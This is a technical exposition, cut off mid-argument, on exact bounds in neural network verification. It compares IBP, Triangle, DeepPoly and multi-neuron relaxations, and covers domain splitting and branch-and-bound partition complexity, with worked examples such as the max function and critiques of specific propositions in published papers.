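IBP can bound a monotone function of one input exactly. An increasing function can be written as a constant plus a sum of the steps φ above, one for each linear piece. On an interval [l, u], every step has its minimum at l and its maximum at u, so IBP can add the minima and maxima separately without error, which gives exactly [f(l), f(u)].

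The absolute value |x| is convex but not monotone. If a network computes it as ρ(x) + ρ(−x), IBP returns [0, 2s] on [−s, s] instead of the true range [0, s], because it adds the maximum of the first term, at x = s, to the maximum of the second, at x = −s. The result of Mirman and colleagues implies that no ReLU network for |x| has exact IBP bounds on every interval. Adding the two-step clip with limits 0 and 1 makes the bounds exact for s = 1, but on [−½, ½] IBP still returns [0, 1] for the clipped network, while the true range is [0, ½].

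Triangle and DeepPoly can each give exact bounds for every convex piecewise linear function of one input, if the function is written as the right ReLU network. The function equals a linear term plus one ReLU for each point where its slope changes. Each ReLU has a positive weight because the slope of a convex function only increases. A ReLU can be nonzero on either the left or the right of its point, with the linear term adjusted to match, so a function with ten slope changes has 1,024 networks of this form. Triangle bounds all of them exactly, because it encloses each ReLU in its convex hull and, for convex functions of one input, adding these hulls gives the exact hull of the whole sum.

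Whether DeepPoly is exact depends more on how the network encodes the function. Take |x| = −x + 2ρ(x) on [−1, 1]. Triangle uses both lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, so the output is at least −x and at least x, and the lower bound is 0. DeepPoly with only y ≥ 0 knows only that the output is at least −x, so it returns −1. The same DeepPoly is exact on ρ(x) + ρ(−x), which also equals |x|, because both terms are at least 0. Baader and colleagues prove that, among networks built as a constant plus positively weighted ReLUs, each convex function has one and only one that this version of DeepPoly bounds exactly. They suggest that training with a tighter relaxation could reach better networks, because more of them are easy to verify, but only if researchers can solve the harder optimisation problems it creates.

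Baader and colleagues leave open whether DeepPoly or Triangle can exactly bound networks that express functions that are neither monotone nor convex. Mao and colleagues write in the fifth version of their paper that networks that single-neuron relaxations bound exactly can express only piecewise linear functions of one input, but nobody has shown that Triangle can exactly bound a network for every such function.

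A multi-neuron relaxation can exactly bound every continuous piecewise linear function of one input. Each such function can be written as a network with a single hidden layer, whose output is an affine function of the input and the ReLU outputs. If the relaxation takes the joint convex hull of the input and all the ReLU outputs, its bounds are exact on every interval, by the same averaging argument that makes Pr exact when r equals the network's depth.

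### Why max defeats Triangle

Even for the two-input function max(x1, x2), Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network has exact Triangle bounds on every box. Max is nondecreasing in both inputs, so a verifier that used this property could find its maximum on a box by evaluating it once, at the corner where both inputs are largest.

The simplest such network is x2 + ρ(x1 − x2). On [0, 1]² the input to the ReLU lies in [−1, 1], so the upper edge of the triangle is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 gives

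x2 + ρ(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1)/2,

which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 1). The true maximum is 1. At that corner the ReLU's input is 0, where the triangle is thickest.

To rule out all other networks, the proof uses the diagonal x1 = x2, where max is not differentiable. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many linear regions, so some point on the diagonal has a small square around it in which every ReLU is always on, always off, or switches exactly on the diagonal. If the square is small enough, the verifier can also identify the stable ReLUs from the intervals it computes.

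Within the square, the input of every ReLU that switches is a function of z = x1 − x2 alone, and its slope changes only at z = 0. A weighted sum of ReLUs applied to multiples of z equals γz + αρ(z) for some γ and α, and applying another ReLU to such an expression gives one of the same form. Baader and colleagues show that replacing these sums and nested ReLUs with the simpler form never loosens the Triangle bounds. They do this layer by layer until the network becomes b + w1x1 + w2x2 + αρ(x1 − x2). The only function of this form that equals max is x2 + ρ(x1 − x2), which Triangle bounds loosely.

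On a square of side s, this network's upper bound exceeds the true maximum by s/2. The original network's bound is at least as loose. So every network for max has some square on which Triangle overshoots by at least half the side. (Euclidean discs don't help: on the disc of radius ½ around (½, ½), Triangle gives the simple network an upper bound of about 1.21, while the true maximum is 1.)

The proof does not choose the square in advance, though. It may be tiny, and the theorem leaves open that a network has exact bounds on [0, 1]² as a whole. The two-step clip provides one, with m = 0 and n = 1:

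g = 1 − ρ(1 − ρ(x2 + ρ(x1 − x2)))

On the unit square, IBP bounds the inner max network by [0, 2] and Triangle bounds it by [0, 1.5], but both return [0, 1] for g. Mao and colleagues write in the fifth version of their paper that no ReLU network encoding max on [0, 1]² has exact single-neuron bounds. If they mean bounds on that one square, g is a counterexample.

On the smaller box [0, 0.5]², the bound on g is loose again. The ReLU's input now lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and Triangle bounds the max network by (x1 + x2 + 0.5)/2, which reaches 0.75. The clip at 1 doesn't lower this, so the bound on g is also 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5. A clip at 0.5 would correct the bound, but the network would then no longer compute max on the rest of the unit square.

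### M1 on the same network

M1 needs no clip. Mao and colleagues work through the same network in the fifth version, with the first affine layer a = x1 − x2 and b = x2. The second value is never negative on the unit square, so its ReLU just copies it and only c = ρ(a) is unstable. M1 takes the hull of the points (a, b, c) and obtains

c ≥ 0,  c ≥ a,  c ≤ a + b,  c ≤ 1 − b.

M1 differs from Triangle in its two upper bounds. Since a + b = x1, these amount to c ≤ x1 and c ≤ 1 − x2. The output is c + x2, so the second bound means it is at most 1. At the corner (1, 1), where Triangle allows c = ½, M1 allows only c = 0.

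These bounds are exact on every box inside the unit square. The output is b + c, an affine function of the three variables in the hull, so the averaging argument for one-layer networks also applies. On [0, 0.5]² the constraint becomes c ≤ 0.5 − b, so the upper bound is 0.5.

| Network and domain | IBP | Triangle | M1 | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max on [0, 1]² | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
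| clipped max on [0, 1]² | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| max on [0, 0.5]² | [0, 1] | [0, 0.75] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| clipped max on [0, 0.5]² | [0, 1] | [0, 0.75] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |

The max function therefore separates M1 from every single-neuron relaxation, provided that the same network must be used for every box. The clipping proof of Theorem 5.1 does not establish such a separation, because a version of the clip also works for IBP.

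Mao and colleagues extend the example to d inputs by taking the maximum step by step. Let y be the larger of x1 and x2, then compare y with x3, and so on:

max(x1, …, xd) = max(… max(max(x1, x2), x3) …, xd)

After the first step, M1 gives the exact range of y. Since y depends only on x1 and x2, it can take any value in that range whatever x3 is, so the possible pairs (y, x3) form a box and the next step repeats the two-input problem. Each comparison has one unstable ReLU, the most M1 can treat jointly in a layer, and the remaining inputs pass through as stable copies. M1 is therefore exact for any number of inputs, and branch and bound with P1 never needs to split this network.

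The error from Triangle grows with each comparison. If the upper bound on the running maximum is U, the triangle constraints give a bound of U + 1/(U + 1) after the next input. On the unit box, U starts at 1 and rises to 1.5 for two inputs, 1.9 for three and about 3.8 for ten, while the true maximum stays at 1.

It is less clear how far this advantage extends beyond max. Corollary 5.2 covers every continuous piecewise linear function, but it uses a different clipped network for each domain. For each function of one input, a single network with one hidden layer is exact on every interval. Neither paper proves that every function of several inputs has a single network that P1 bounds exactly on every box.

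### A single-neuron relaxation that bounds max exactly

The comparison also depends on what counts as a single-neuron relaxation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a relaxation that is exact for max on the unit square. For a ReLU y = ρ(w·x + b) whose inputs x range over a box, this relaxation is the convex hull of all pairs (x, y). The extended formulation obtains the same set using auxiliary variables, which the paper's description avoids.

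The lower bounds are the usual y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b. For the upper bounds, let p_i be the end of input i's interval at which w_i x_i is smallest, and q_i the end at which it is largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of w·x + b when the inputs in I are at p_i and the others at q_i. Whenever ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding one more input h to I makes it negative, the hull satisfies

y ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i(x_i − p_i) + ℓ(I)(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h).

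For ρ(x1 − x2) on the unit square, p_1 = 0 and p_2 = 1. ℓ(I) is 0 when I contains exactly one input and −1 when it contains both. This gives the same two upper bounds as M1, y ≤ x1 and y ≤ 1 − x2. The second bound implies that the output x2 + y is at most 1.

A ReLU with ten inputs can have up to 1,260 of these upper bounds, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all. Their algorithm finds the bound that a candidate solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs, so the linear program only needs to include bounds as violations are found. In their experiments, even the faster of their two verifiers proved more than the best possible verifier based on Triangle.

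They call the relaxation single-neuron because each constraint involves only one ReLU. It is multi-neuron under Mao and colleagues' definition, because a single-neuron constraint may contain only the ReLU's own input and output, and x holds the outputs of several neurons. Mao and colleagues note that M_k uses a similar idea. k-ReLU counts as multi-neuron but still returns 1.5 for max, because it is no tighter than Triangle when a layer has only one unstable ReLU.

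The relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues is also not equivalent to M1, and the difference appears with three inputs. The second ReLU in the nested network computes ρ(x2 + c − x3), where c is the output of the first, and their relaxation treats x2, c and x3 as independent numbers in [0, 1]. At x1 = 1, x2 = ½, c = ½ and x3 = 1, the ReLU's input is 0, but the hull allows an output of ½, the average of the outputs at x2 = c = 1 and x2 = c = 0 with x3 = 1. The upper bound on the maximum is therefore at least 1.5. Adding a ReLU neuron that takes x2 + c as its input corrects this. It leaves the function unchanged because x2 + c is never negative, and the verifier can bound its output by [0, 1]. The next ReLU then has two inputs that fill a box, and the upper bound is 1 again.

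## Splitting the input domain into convex pieces

Splitting the domain leaves the network unchanged and doesn't require knowing its minimum or maximum in advance. The verifier covers the input domain X with convex polytopes H_1, …, H_ν, runs its relaxation on each one, and returns the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound. This is sound because every input lies in some piece, and the bounds for that piece contain its output. The result is exact if the relaxation is exact on every piece, and sometimes even if it isn't. For example, if f has a maximum of 1 on one piece but the relaxation gives an upper bound of 2 there, the error doesn't affect the overall upper bound if f reaches 3 on another piece.

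In *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2021), Brendon Anderson, Ma and colleagues prove that splitting never loosens the Triangle bounds of a network with one hidden layer, as long as the verifier's intervals for the neurons don't widen on the smaller pieces. They also point out that a badly chosen split may not tighten the bounds at all. (Ross Anderson, who helped develop the mixed-integer formulations described earlier, is a different person.)

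### Pieces whose images stay convex

P1 can be loose when a ReLU layer bends the image of the domain into a nonconvex set, as in the running example, but the image of a smaller piece may still be convex. Proposition 5.3 in the fifth version of the paper by Mao and colleagues turns this into a condition. Let f_j be the part of the network up to and including the affine map after the j-th ReLU layer. Suppose that H_1, …, H_ν are convex polytopes inside X, that f(X) = f(H_1) ∪ … ∪ f(H_ν), and that f_j(H_k) is a convex polytope for every j and k. Then

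min f(X) = min over k of the lower bound of P1 on H_k,
max f(X) = max over k of the upper bound of P1 on H_k.

The proof follows one piece H through the network, treating affine maps and ReLU layers as separate steps. Let S_0 = H, and let S_i be the set of values the network produces after i steps. Assume the relaxed set after step i − 1 is exactly S_{i−1}, which is true at the start. P1 then takes the convex hull of all pairs (v, w), where v is in S_{i−1} and w is the output of step i at v. Dropping v from each pair turns this hull into conv(S_i). If S_i is convex, conv(S_i) = S_i, so the relaxation adds no values. If this holds at every step, the final relaxed set is f(H), and both bounds are exact on H.

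This induction is Lemma G.1 in the paper, and it requires a convex image after every step, including the ReLU layers. The proposition requires convex images only after affine maps, and its proof cites the lemma without addressing the difference. The proposition is still correct. Suppose a ReLU layer produces a nonconvex set T. P1 replaces T with conv(T), which the next affine map W sends to conv(W(T)). If W(T) is convex, then conv(W(T)) = W(T), so the extra points in conv(T) cause no error. The image after the last affine map does not need a check, because a weighted average of outputs cannot fall below the smallest or rise above the largest. For the same reason, P1 is exact on networks with one hidden layer, which therefore never need a split under P1.

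Suitable pieces always exist. If the verifier splits X wherever any ReLU switches between active and inactive, the network is affine on every piece, and affine maps send convex polytopes to convex polytopes. P1 with splitting is therefore complete. Triangle is also exact on these pieces, but P1 can often stop splitting while the pieces are still larger than these.

Together, the pieces must produce every output, but they do not have to cover X. In the running example, where h1 = ρ(x + 1), h2 = ρ(x) and f = 2|h1 − 1| + 2|h2 − ½| on [−1, 1], f takes every value in [1, 3] on each half of the domain, so either half would be enough. A verifier can rarely determine this in advance, so in practice it covers all of X.

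### Building the pieces layer by layer

Algorithm 1 in the same paper looks for suitable pieces by moving through the network one step at a time. It keeps a list of pairs (H, S), where H is a piece of the domain and S is its image so far, and starts with the single pair (X, X). At each step it computes the new image of every S. If the new image is a convex polytope, the algorithm replaces S with it and leaves H whole. If not, it divides H into as few convex polytopes as possible, each with a convex image, and puts them on the list. At the end it runs P1 on every piece and combines the bounds.

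On the running example it proceeds as follows.

| After this step | Pieces of the domain | Images |
|---|---|---|
| first affine map | [−1, 1] | one segment, from (0, −1) to (2, 1) |
| first ReLU layer | [−1, 0] and [0, 1] | segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (1, 0) to (2, 1) |
| second affine map | [−1, 0] and [0, 1] | two segments |
| second ReLU layer | [−1, 0], [0, ½] and [½, 1] | three segments |
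| last affine map | [−1, 0], [0, ½] and [½, 1] | [1, 3], the single value 1, and [1, 3] |

The last images are the exact output sets of the three pieces. The algorithm could read the minimum and maximum directly from them, so the final calls to P1 are redundant. Mao and colleagues describe the algorithm at a high level and leave a practical version to future work.

They name two steps that may need a lot of computation. One is dividing an image into convex pieces. A ReLU layer with k unstable neurons can split S into as many as 2^k parts with different signs, and each part of the image also has to come from a convex part of the domain. This can require more cuts. Suppose a network first computes y = max(x1, x2) on the unit square and then passes on both y and ρ(y − ½). The image bends at y = ½, so the natural division is into y ≤ ½ and y ≥ ½. But the inputs with y ≥ ½ form an L-shape, which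 is not convex. To cover it, the verifier needs two rectangles. (Here it could use the rectangle x1 ≥ ½ alone, because that already produces every y from ½ to 1.)

The other step that takes a lot of computation is merging redundant pieces. Merging is useful, for example, for the network x2 + ρ(x1 − x2), whose first ReLU layer outputs the pair (ρ(x1 − x2), x2). The half of the unit square with x1 ≥ x2 maps to a full triangle, while the other half maps to one edge of that triangle. A verifier that splits the square by the sign of x1 − x2 gets two pieces, which can be merged into one because the image of the whole square is convex. The pseudocode includes an instruction to keep the number of pieces small, but no merging step.

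Mao and colleagues give no cost for testing whether an image is convex, which the algorithm has to do for every pair at every step. For the image of a whole subnetwork, the test is as hard as verification itself. The following argument is not in the paper. Take any network F on X and a limit t, add an input s with values in [−1, 1], and build a network with the two outputs

s and min(ρ(F(x) − t), ρ(s)).

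If F never exceeds t, the second output is always 0 and the image is a line segment, which is convex. If F exceeds t somewhere, the image contains a point with s > 0 and a positive second coordinate, but every image point with s ≤ 0 has second coordinate 0. The midpoint between that point and (−1, 0) has s ≤ 0 and a positive second coordinate, so it lies outside the image, and the image is not convex. A convexity test would therefore decide whether F ever exceeds t.

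This problem is easier for Algorithm 1, because it tests one layer at a time on a polytope it has already computed. The direct method is to divide that polytope by the signs of its unstable coordinates, apply the ReLU to each part, and check whether the union of the results is convex. With k unstable neurons, this again means up to 2^k parts. Some such growth is unavoidable because exact verification is coNP-hard.

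### Exact bounds without convex images

On the running example, Algorithm 1 makes one more cut than necessary. After a single cut at x = 0, P1 and even Triangle return the exact bounds.

| Cuts | IBP | Triangle | P1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | [0, 6] | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| x = 0 | [0, 4] | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| x = 0 and x = ½ | [0, 3] | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |

On the left half all neurons are stable and f = 1 − 2x, which ranges from 1 to 3. On the right half, h1 − 1 = x and h2 = x, so the network computes

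f = 2x + 2p + 2q, with p = ρ(x − ½) and q = ρ(½ − x).

p and q belong to unstable neurons. The lower edges of their triangles give p + q ≥ |x − ½|, so f is at least 2x + 2|x − ½|, which is at least 1. The upper edges are p ≤ x/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2, so f is at most 2x + 1, which is at most 3. Triangle is therefore exact, and so is P1, because it is at least as tight.

The cut at ½ comes from the second ReLU layer, which maps the right half to a bent line. But f is an affine function of that layer's outputs, so replacing the bent line with its convex hull cannot change f's minimum or maximum. The stricter rule in Algorithm 1 and Lemma G.1 requires this cut, but Proposition 5.3 doesn't, because its condition applies only to images after affine maps.

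The proposition's condition can also fail on a network that P1 bounds exactly. One example keeps the first layer of the running example, passes h1 and h2 unchanged through a second ReLU layer, and outputs h1 + h2. After the second affine map, the image of [−1, 1] is the bent line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the condition requires a cut at 0. On the convex hull of this line, h1 + h2 ranges from 0 to 3. The network reaches both values at the ends of the line, so P1 is exact without a cut.

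Mao and colleagues nevertheless call the conditions "not only sufficient, but also necessary". Their explanation supports a weaker claim. If the image of a piece is not convex after some layer, P1 is inexact for at least one network that begins with the same layers. Let U be the image, let u* be a point in its hull but not in U, and let the remaining layers compute the sum of |u_i − u*_i| over all coordinates. The true minimum is positive because u* is not in U, but P1 returns 0. The running example has this form, with u* = (1, ½) and a weight of 2 on each term. Convexity is thus necessary if the bounds must be exact for any choice of later layers. For a given network, a verifier that cuts until all images are convex may make more cuts than it needs.

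### Cuts through neurons and cuts through inputs

The best place to split the domain depends on the relaxation used to bound the network's output on each piece. Exchanging the two inputs of the earlier network for max gives x1 + ρ(x2 − x1), whose true maximum on the unit square is 1.

Suppose the verifier divides the square into N equal strips along x1. On the strip where x1 lies between k/N and (k + 1)/N, the ReLU's input is at most 1 − k/N. IBP adds the largest value of each term:

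(k + 1)/N + 1 − k/N = 1 + 1/N.

The bound is the same for every strip. Ten strips give 1.1 and a thousand give 1.001, but no finite number gives 1. Strips along x2 don't improve the IBP bound, which stays at 2 because in the top strip x2 can be 1 while x1 still ranges from 0 to 1. Cutting along both inputs to make an N by N grid gives 1 + 1/N again, so the grid uses N² squares to get the same bound as N strips along x1.

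Cutting the square once along x1 = x2, where the ReLU switches, gives two pieces. The network computes x1 on one piece and x2 on the other, and Triangle returns exactly 1 on both. The cut doesn't improve IBP's bound, because IBP still treats x1 and x2 − x1 as independent where x2 ≥ x1. P1 needs no cut because the network has only one hidden layer.

| Cuts | IBP upper bound | Triangle upper bound | P1 upper bound |
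|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| N strips along x1 | 1 + 1/N | 1 + 1/(N + 1) | 1 |
| N strips along x2 | 2 | 1 + 1/(N + 1) | 1 |
| one cut along x1 = x2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| one cut along x1 + x2 = 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The last row shows that an oblique cut isn't always better than one along an axis. The line x1 + x2 = 1 divides the square in half, but the half that contains (1, 1) still has ReLU inputs from −1 to 1, so the Triangle bound is as loose as before. A cut parallel to the switching line, such as x2 − x1 = 0.25, lowers the bound to 1.2, and one at a distance of 0.01 from the line lowers it to about 1.01. A verifier can therefore cut slightly off the switching line and still prove that the output stays below 1.1, but to find the exact maximum it has to cut on the line itself.

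With boxes, Triangle also never reaches a bound of 1, because some box has to contain the corner (1, 1), and the ReLU is unstable on any such box with positive width in both directions. But Triangle needs far fewer boxes than IBP to get close. To prove an upper bound of 1.001, the verifier can divide the square into quarters and keep dividing only the quarter that contains (1, 1), since the others have bounds of at most 1. It finishes with 28 boxes. With IBP, every box along the top edge overshoots by its own width, so the same proof needs at least 1,000 boxes, however the verifier arranges them.

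Cutting along a first-layer neuron is simple because its input is an affine function of x, so the boundary between on and off is a hyperplane. For deeper neurons, this boundary can bend. For instance, a neuron with input |x| − ½ is on at both ends of [−1, 1] and off in the middle, so the inputs that turn it on don't form a convex set. A verifier based on linear programming can still constrain the sign of that neuron's input in its relaxation, but to get the convex pieces of the input domain that Proposition 5.3 requires, it must first split the earlier neurons that cause the bend.

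### Choosing a cut for Triangle

Anderson and colleagues study which neuron to split first. They maximise a weighted sum of the outputs of one ReLU layer, c·ρ(Wx), over a polytope X, and use Triangle to bound it. If the verifier cuts X along the switching hyperplane of each of the n neurons, all neurons are stable on every part and the error disappears. They first published this result in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020), a conference paper they later extended. Making all n cuts can take 2^n linear programs, so in both papers they look for the best single cut.

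In their experiments, they use a simple score. For a neuron with weight c_i and inputs between l_i < 0 and u_i > 0, it is

ρ(c_i) · u_i l_i/(u_i − l_i),

and the verifier splits the neuron with the lowest score. The fraction is negative, and its size is the thickness of the neuron's triangle at 0. Neurons with negative weights score 0. The linear program wants their outputs to be as small as possible, so it uses the two lower edges of the triangle, which agree with the ReLU.

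Their Theorem 8 derives a longer formula from an upper bound on the relaxation error:

ρ(c_i) · l_i/(u_i − l_i) · (u_i − min(‖w_i‖* d(X), u_i)).

Here d(X) is the diameter of X in some norm, and ‖w_i‖* is the dual norm of the neuron's weight vector. The neuron's input can vary over X by at most the product of the two. Anderson and colleagues get the simple score by treating this product as close to 0.

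That step does not work, because the longer formula is 0 for every neuron. The paper assumes that l_i and u_i are exact, so the input of an unstable neuron varies by u_i − l_i over X. The product is therefore at least u_i − l_i, which is larger than u_i because l_i is negative. The minimum in the formula is then u_i, and the last factor is 0. For a stable neuron, the paper sets one end of the interval to 0, and the formula is again 0. Theorem 8 is formally correct, but it cannot be used to rank neurons.

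The simple score has a better justification, which the paper doesn't give. Let x̃ be the input at the linear program's solution, and compare the relaxed outputs with the real outputs at x̃. A neuron with a positive weight can exceed its real output by at most the thickness of its triangle, and a neuron with a negative weight adds no error. The total error is therefore at most

Σ_i ρ(c_i) · (−u_i l_i)/(u_i − l_i).

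Splitting a neuron removes its term from the sum on both parts, and the other terms cannot grow because the intervals only shrink. The neuron with the lowest score has the largest term, so the rule minimises a worst-case bound, though a different one from the paper's. For x1 + ρ(x2 − x1), the sum has a single term of ½, which equals the gap between Triangle's 1.5 and the true maximum.

Choosing several cuts to minimise the actual error is much harder. Anderson and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to choose a given number of first-layer neurons to split so that the resulting bound is as tight as possible. They encode the NP-hard problem of choosing K sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible. The chosen sets correspond to the neurons that the verifier leaves unsplit. Because sets can overlap, the K smallest sets may not have the smallest union.

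Finding the best single neuron to branch on takes only polynomial time, although the paper's introduction describes this as the hard problem. With n neurons in the first layer, the verifier can try each one by solving 2n linear programs in total. The hardness result applies only when the number of cuts can grow with the network. In practice, a verifier may split thousands of times, and solving 2n linear programs for each split takes too long, so a score that is quick to compute is still useful.

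For deeper networks, Anderson and colleagues offer a heuristic. They run the unperturbed input through the network and find the two neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. They treat each layer like a classifier's output, with weight −1 for the neuron with the largest output, 1 for the runner-up and 0 for the rest. Only the runner-up can then have a nonzero score, so the heuristic considers at most one neuron per layer.

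They tested their methods on classifiers for MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR10 and the Wisconsin breast cancer data. On small and medium-sized networks with one hidden layer, their linear programming scheme outperformed filtered smart branching, a method that quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. On large, deep networks, the two performed about equally well. This fits the theory, which covers only networks with one hidden layer.

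### Equal slices for a semidefinite relaxation

Anderson and colleagues also split the domain for a semidefinite relaxation, where they cut along the coordinate axes. This relaxation puts the number 1, the inputs x and the ReLU outputs z into one vector and works with the matrix P of all products of two entries. Since P should come from a single vector, the exact problem requires it to have rank 1. The relaxation drops this requirement, which leaves a convex problem. It is tighter than Triangle but takes more computation.

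The constraints on P involve the interval of each input, but they don't use intervals for the inputs of the ReLUs. Narrower inputs therefore tighten the relaxation directly. To measure the remaining looseness, Anderson and colleagues define a gap that is 0 whenever P has rank 1. For a domain split into several parts, they prove that the gap is at most

¼ Σ_i (largest width of input i on any part)².

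If the verifier may cut along only one input, equal slices minimise this bound, because unequal slices would leave one wider than the rest. Cutting input i into p equal slices divides its term by p² and leaves the other terms unchanged. For two inputs of widths 2 and 1, the bound starts at 1.25. Halving the wider input reduces it to 0.5, while halving the narrower one reduces it to about 1.06.

The argument gives only limited support for equal slices, because the paper does not show that a gap of 0, which is necessary for rank 1, is also sufficient, and a smaller gap doesn't guarantee a smaller error in the output. Anderson and colleagues use a separate bound on the output error to choose which input to cut. They also note that the best partition may not follow the axes and that finding it is an open problem. In their experiments, the split semidefinite relaxation certified a higher percentage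 of inputs than the split linear program.

### Bisecting the input box

The simplest way to split a box is to halve the interval of one input. Both halves are also boxes, so any verifier that works with intervals can continue as before. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei et al., 2018) introduced ReluVal, which splits the domain this way. Where possible, ReluVal bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves some of the dependence that IBP ignores. If the bounds don't settle the property, it bisects the interval of one input and tries again on both halves. It chooses the input that the gradient suggests has the most influence on the output.

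Bisection chooses its cuts without regard to where the ReLUs switch. On [−1, 1] the running example happens to need a cut at the midpoint. On [−1, 2] it still needs one at 0, but 0 is one third of the way along the interval, and repeated halving never reaches that point. After each bisection some piece still contains 0 in its interior. If that piece is [−a, b] and b is at most ½, the lower bound from Triangle or P1 on it is

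1 − 2ab/(a + b).

| Bisections of the piece around 0 | That piece | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 2] | 0 |
| 1 | [−1, ½] | 1/3 |
| 2 | [−¼, ½] | 2/3 |
| 3 | [−¼, ⅛] | 5/6 |

The error halves with every further bisection but never becomes 0. The true minimum is 1, so a verifier can prove that f stays above 0.9 with four bisections. It can never prove by bisection that f is at least 1, although a single split on the neuron h2 is enough to prove it. In general, a verifier can use bisection to prove that f stays above a threshold if the true minimum is strictly above that threshold and the relaxation error shrinks to 0 with the size of the box. If the minimum equals the threshold, bisection may run forever. Completeness as defined here requires the exact minimum, so bisection alone is not complete with IBP, Triangle or P1.

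Bisection is practical mainly for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so halving every input once produces only 32 boxes. Each cut narrows the intervals of many neurons, and can stabilise many ReLUs at once if they depend mainly on the input being cut. For an image with 784 pixels, halving every input once would produce about 10^236 boxes, and halving a single pixel may barely change the output bounds. Splitting on neurons is more promising for images, especially when the perturbation is small and most ReLUs are stable, because the number of possible splits depends on the number of unstable neurons.

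## Counting the subproblems

Branch and bound with Triangle always finishes, because every split fixes the state of one more neuron, but with n unstable neurons it may have to close up to 2^n subproblems. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) treats the number of subproblems as a good approximation of total bounding time, which makes it a natural way to compare verifiers. This number depends on the relaxation, the order of the splits, and the criterion for closing a subproblem.

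### Two stopping rules

In Definition 5.4, Mao and colleagues define the partition complexity of a complete method on a network f and a domain X as the maximum number of subproblems it needs to solve to find the exact bounds. Since f and X are fixed, this maximum is mainly over the order in which the verifier splits neurons. The count here includes only the subproblems that the verifier solves without splitting them further. If there are ν of these, the verifier has also bounded and then split ν − 1 larger ones, for a total of 2ν − 1 bounding problems.

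The fifth version of the paper gives each kind of relaxation its own rule for closing a piece. With a single-neuron relaxation, the verifier closes a piece only when every neuron is stable on it. With P1, the verifier closes a piece once its image is convex after every layer. Either condition guarantees exact bounds, as long as the single-neuron relaxation isn't IBP.

By Proposition 5.6 of that version, P1 never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation. To prove this, suppose P1 runs with any branching order until it has closed every piece. It splits a piece only if the image of that piece is not convex after some layer. Some neuron must then be unstable on the piece, because if every neuron were stable, the network would be affine there and all the images would be convex. The single-neuron procedure would therefore have split this piece too, and could have chosen the same neuron.

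So P1's tree of splits is also the beginning of a valid tree for the single-neuron procedure. Some of the pieces that P1 closes may still contain unstable neurons, and the single-neuron procedure has to keep splitting those pieces. Each extra split replaces one piece with two, so the extended tree has at least as many closed pieces as the original. This holds for P1's largest tree in particular, which proves the proposition.

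The same argument gives the condition for equality. The two counts are equal exactly when some largest tree of the single-neuron procedure contains no piece that P1 could have closed before splitting it. The running example, f = 2|h1 − 1| + 2|h2 − ½| on [−1, 1], is such a case. Its neurons switch only at x = 0 and x = ½, so the single-neuron procedure always closes three pieces. If P1 splits at ½ first, it can close [½, 1], but [−1, ½] still contains the bend at 0 and needs another split. That makes three pieces for P1 as well. (A single cut at 0 would have been enough for either relaxation, but partition complexity counts the worst order.)

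The paper makes stronger claims elsewhere than the proposition supports. The abstract says that single-neuron relaxations have "worse partition complexity", and the introduction and discussion call the complexity of multi-neuron relaxations "strictly lower". The proposition proves only that the multi-neuron complexity is at most the single-neuron complexity, and the two are equal in the running example.

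### What the February version claimed

The fourth version, from February 2026, had a different Proposition 5.6, which compared both counts with the number of activation patterns. Writing A(f, X) for the number of distinct patterns of f on X, it claimed

pieces with a multi-neuron relaxation ≤ A(f, X) ≤ pieces with a single-neuron relaxation.

The second inequality fails for a single ReLU. On [−1, 1], ρ(x) has two activation patterns, on and off, but Triangle already gives the exact range, [0, 1], as Mao and colleagues compute in their background section. Triangle therefore needs only one piece, but the proposition requires at least two.

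Triangle's bounds can be exact on a subproblem that still has unstable neurons, although their absence is "the only guarantee" of exactness according to the February proof. A verifier can often confirm exactness by running the network on the linear program's solutions, here x = 1 and x = −1.

If the verifier must keep splitting until every neuron is stable, ρ(x) takes two pieces. The fifth version states this rule explicitly and drops A(f, X) from the proposition. Its appendix on the maximum function still refers to a lower bound "established in Proposition 5.6", a reference left over from the earlier statement.

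### The maximum of d inputs

For some networks, the two counts are very far apart. The network for max(x1, …, xd) from the earlier case study keeps a running maximum y_i of the first i inputs and updates it with one ReLU per step:

y_{i+1} = x_{i+1} + ρ(y_i − x_{i+1}), starting from y_1 = x_1.

On the unit box, each new input can lie above or below the running maximum regardless of the earlier inputs, so all 2^(d−1) activation patterns of the d − 1 ReLUs occur. The single-neuron rule solves a separate subproblem for each pattern, which makes 512 for ten inputs. P1 solves only one, because the image of the box stays convex at every layer.

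Mao and colleagues also argue that Triangle needs all these splits. After the first neuron is split, the running maximum is x1 on one piece and x2 on the other. Either can still take any value from 0 to 1, so each piece leaves a maximum of d − 1 inputs, which Triangle again bounds loosely. This repeats at every later neuron until none is left.

This argument assumes that the verifier splits the neurons from first to last.

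### Stopping as soon as the property is proved

In practice, verifiers don't need every neuron to be stable before they stop splitting. To prove that an output is positive, they usually stop splitting a subproblem once its lower bound is positive, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes. The following calculation, which is not in any of these papers, applies the same idea to max. The verifier uses Triangle to prove that the output is at most 1, and it stops splitting a piece once its upper bound is 1 or less.

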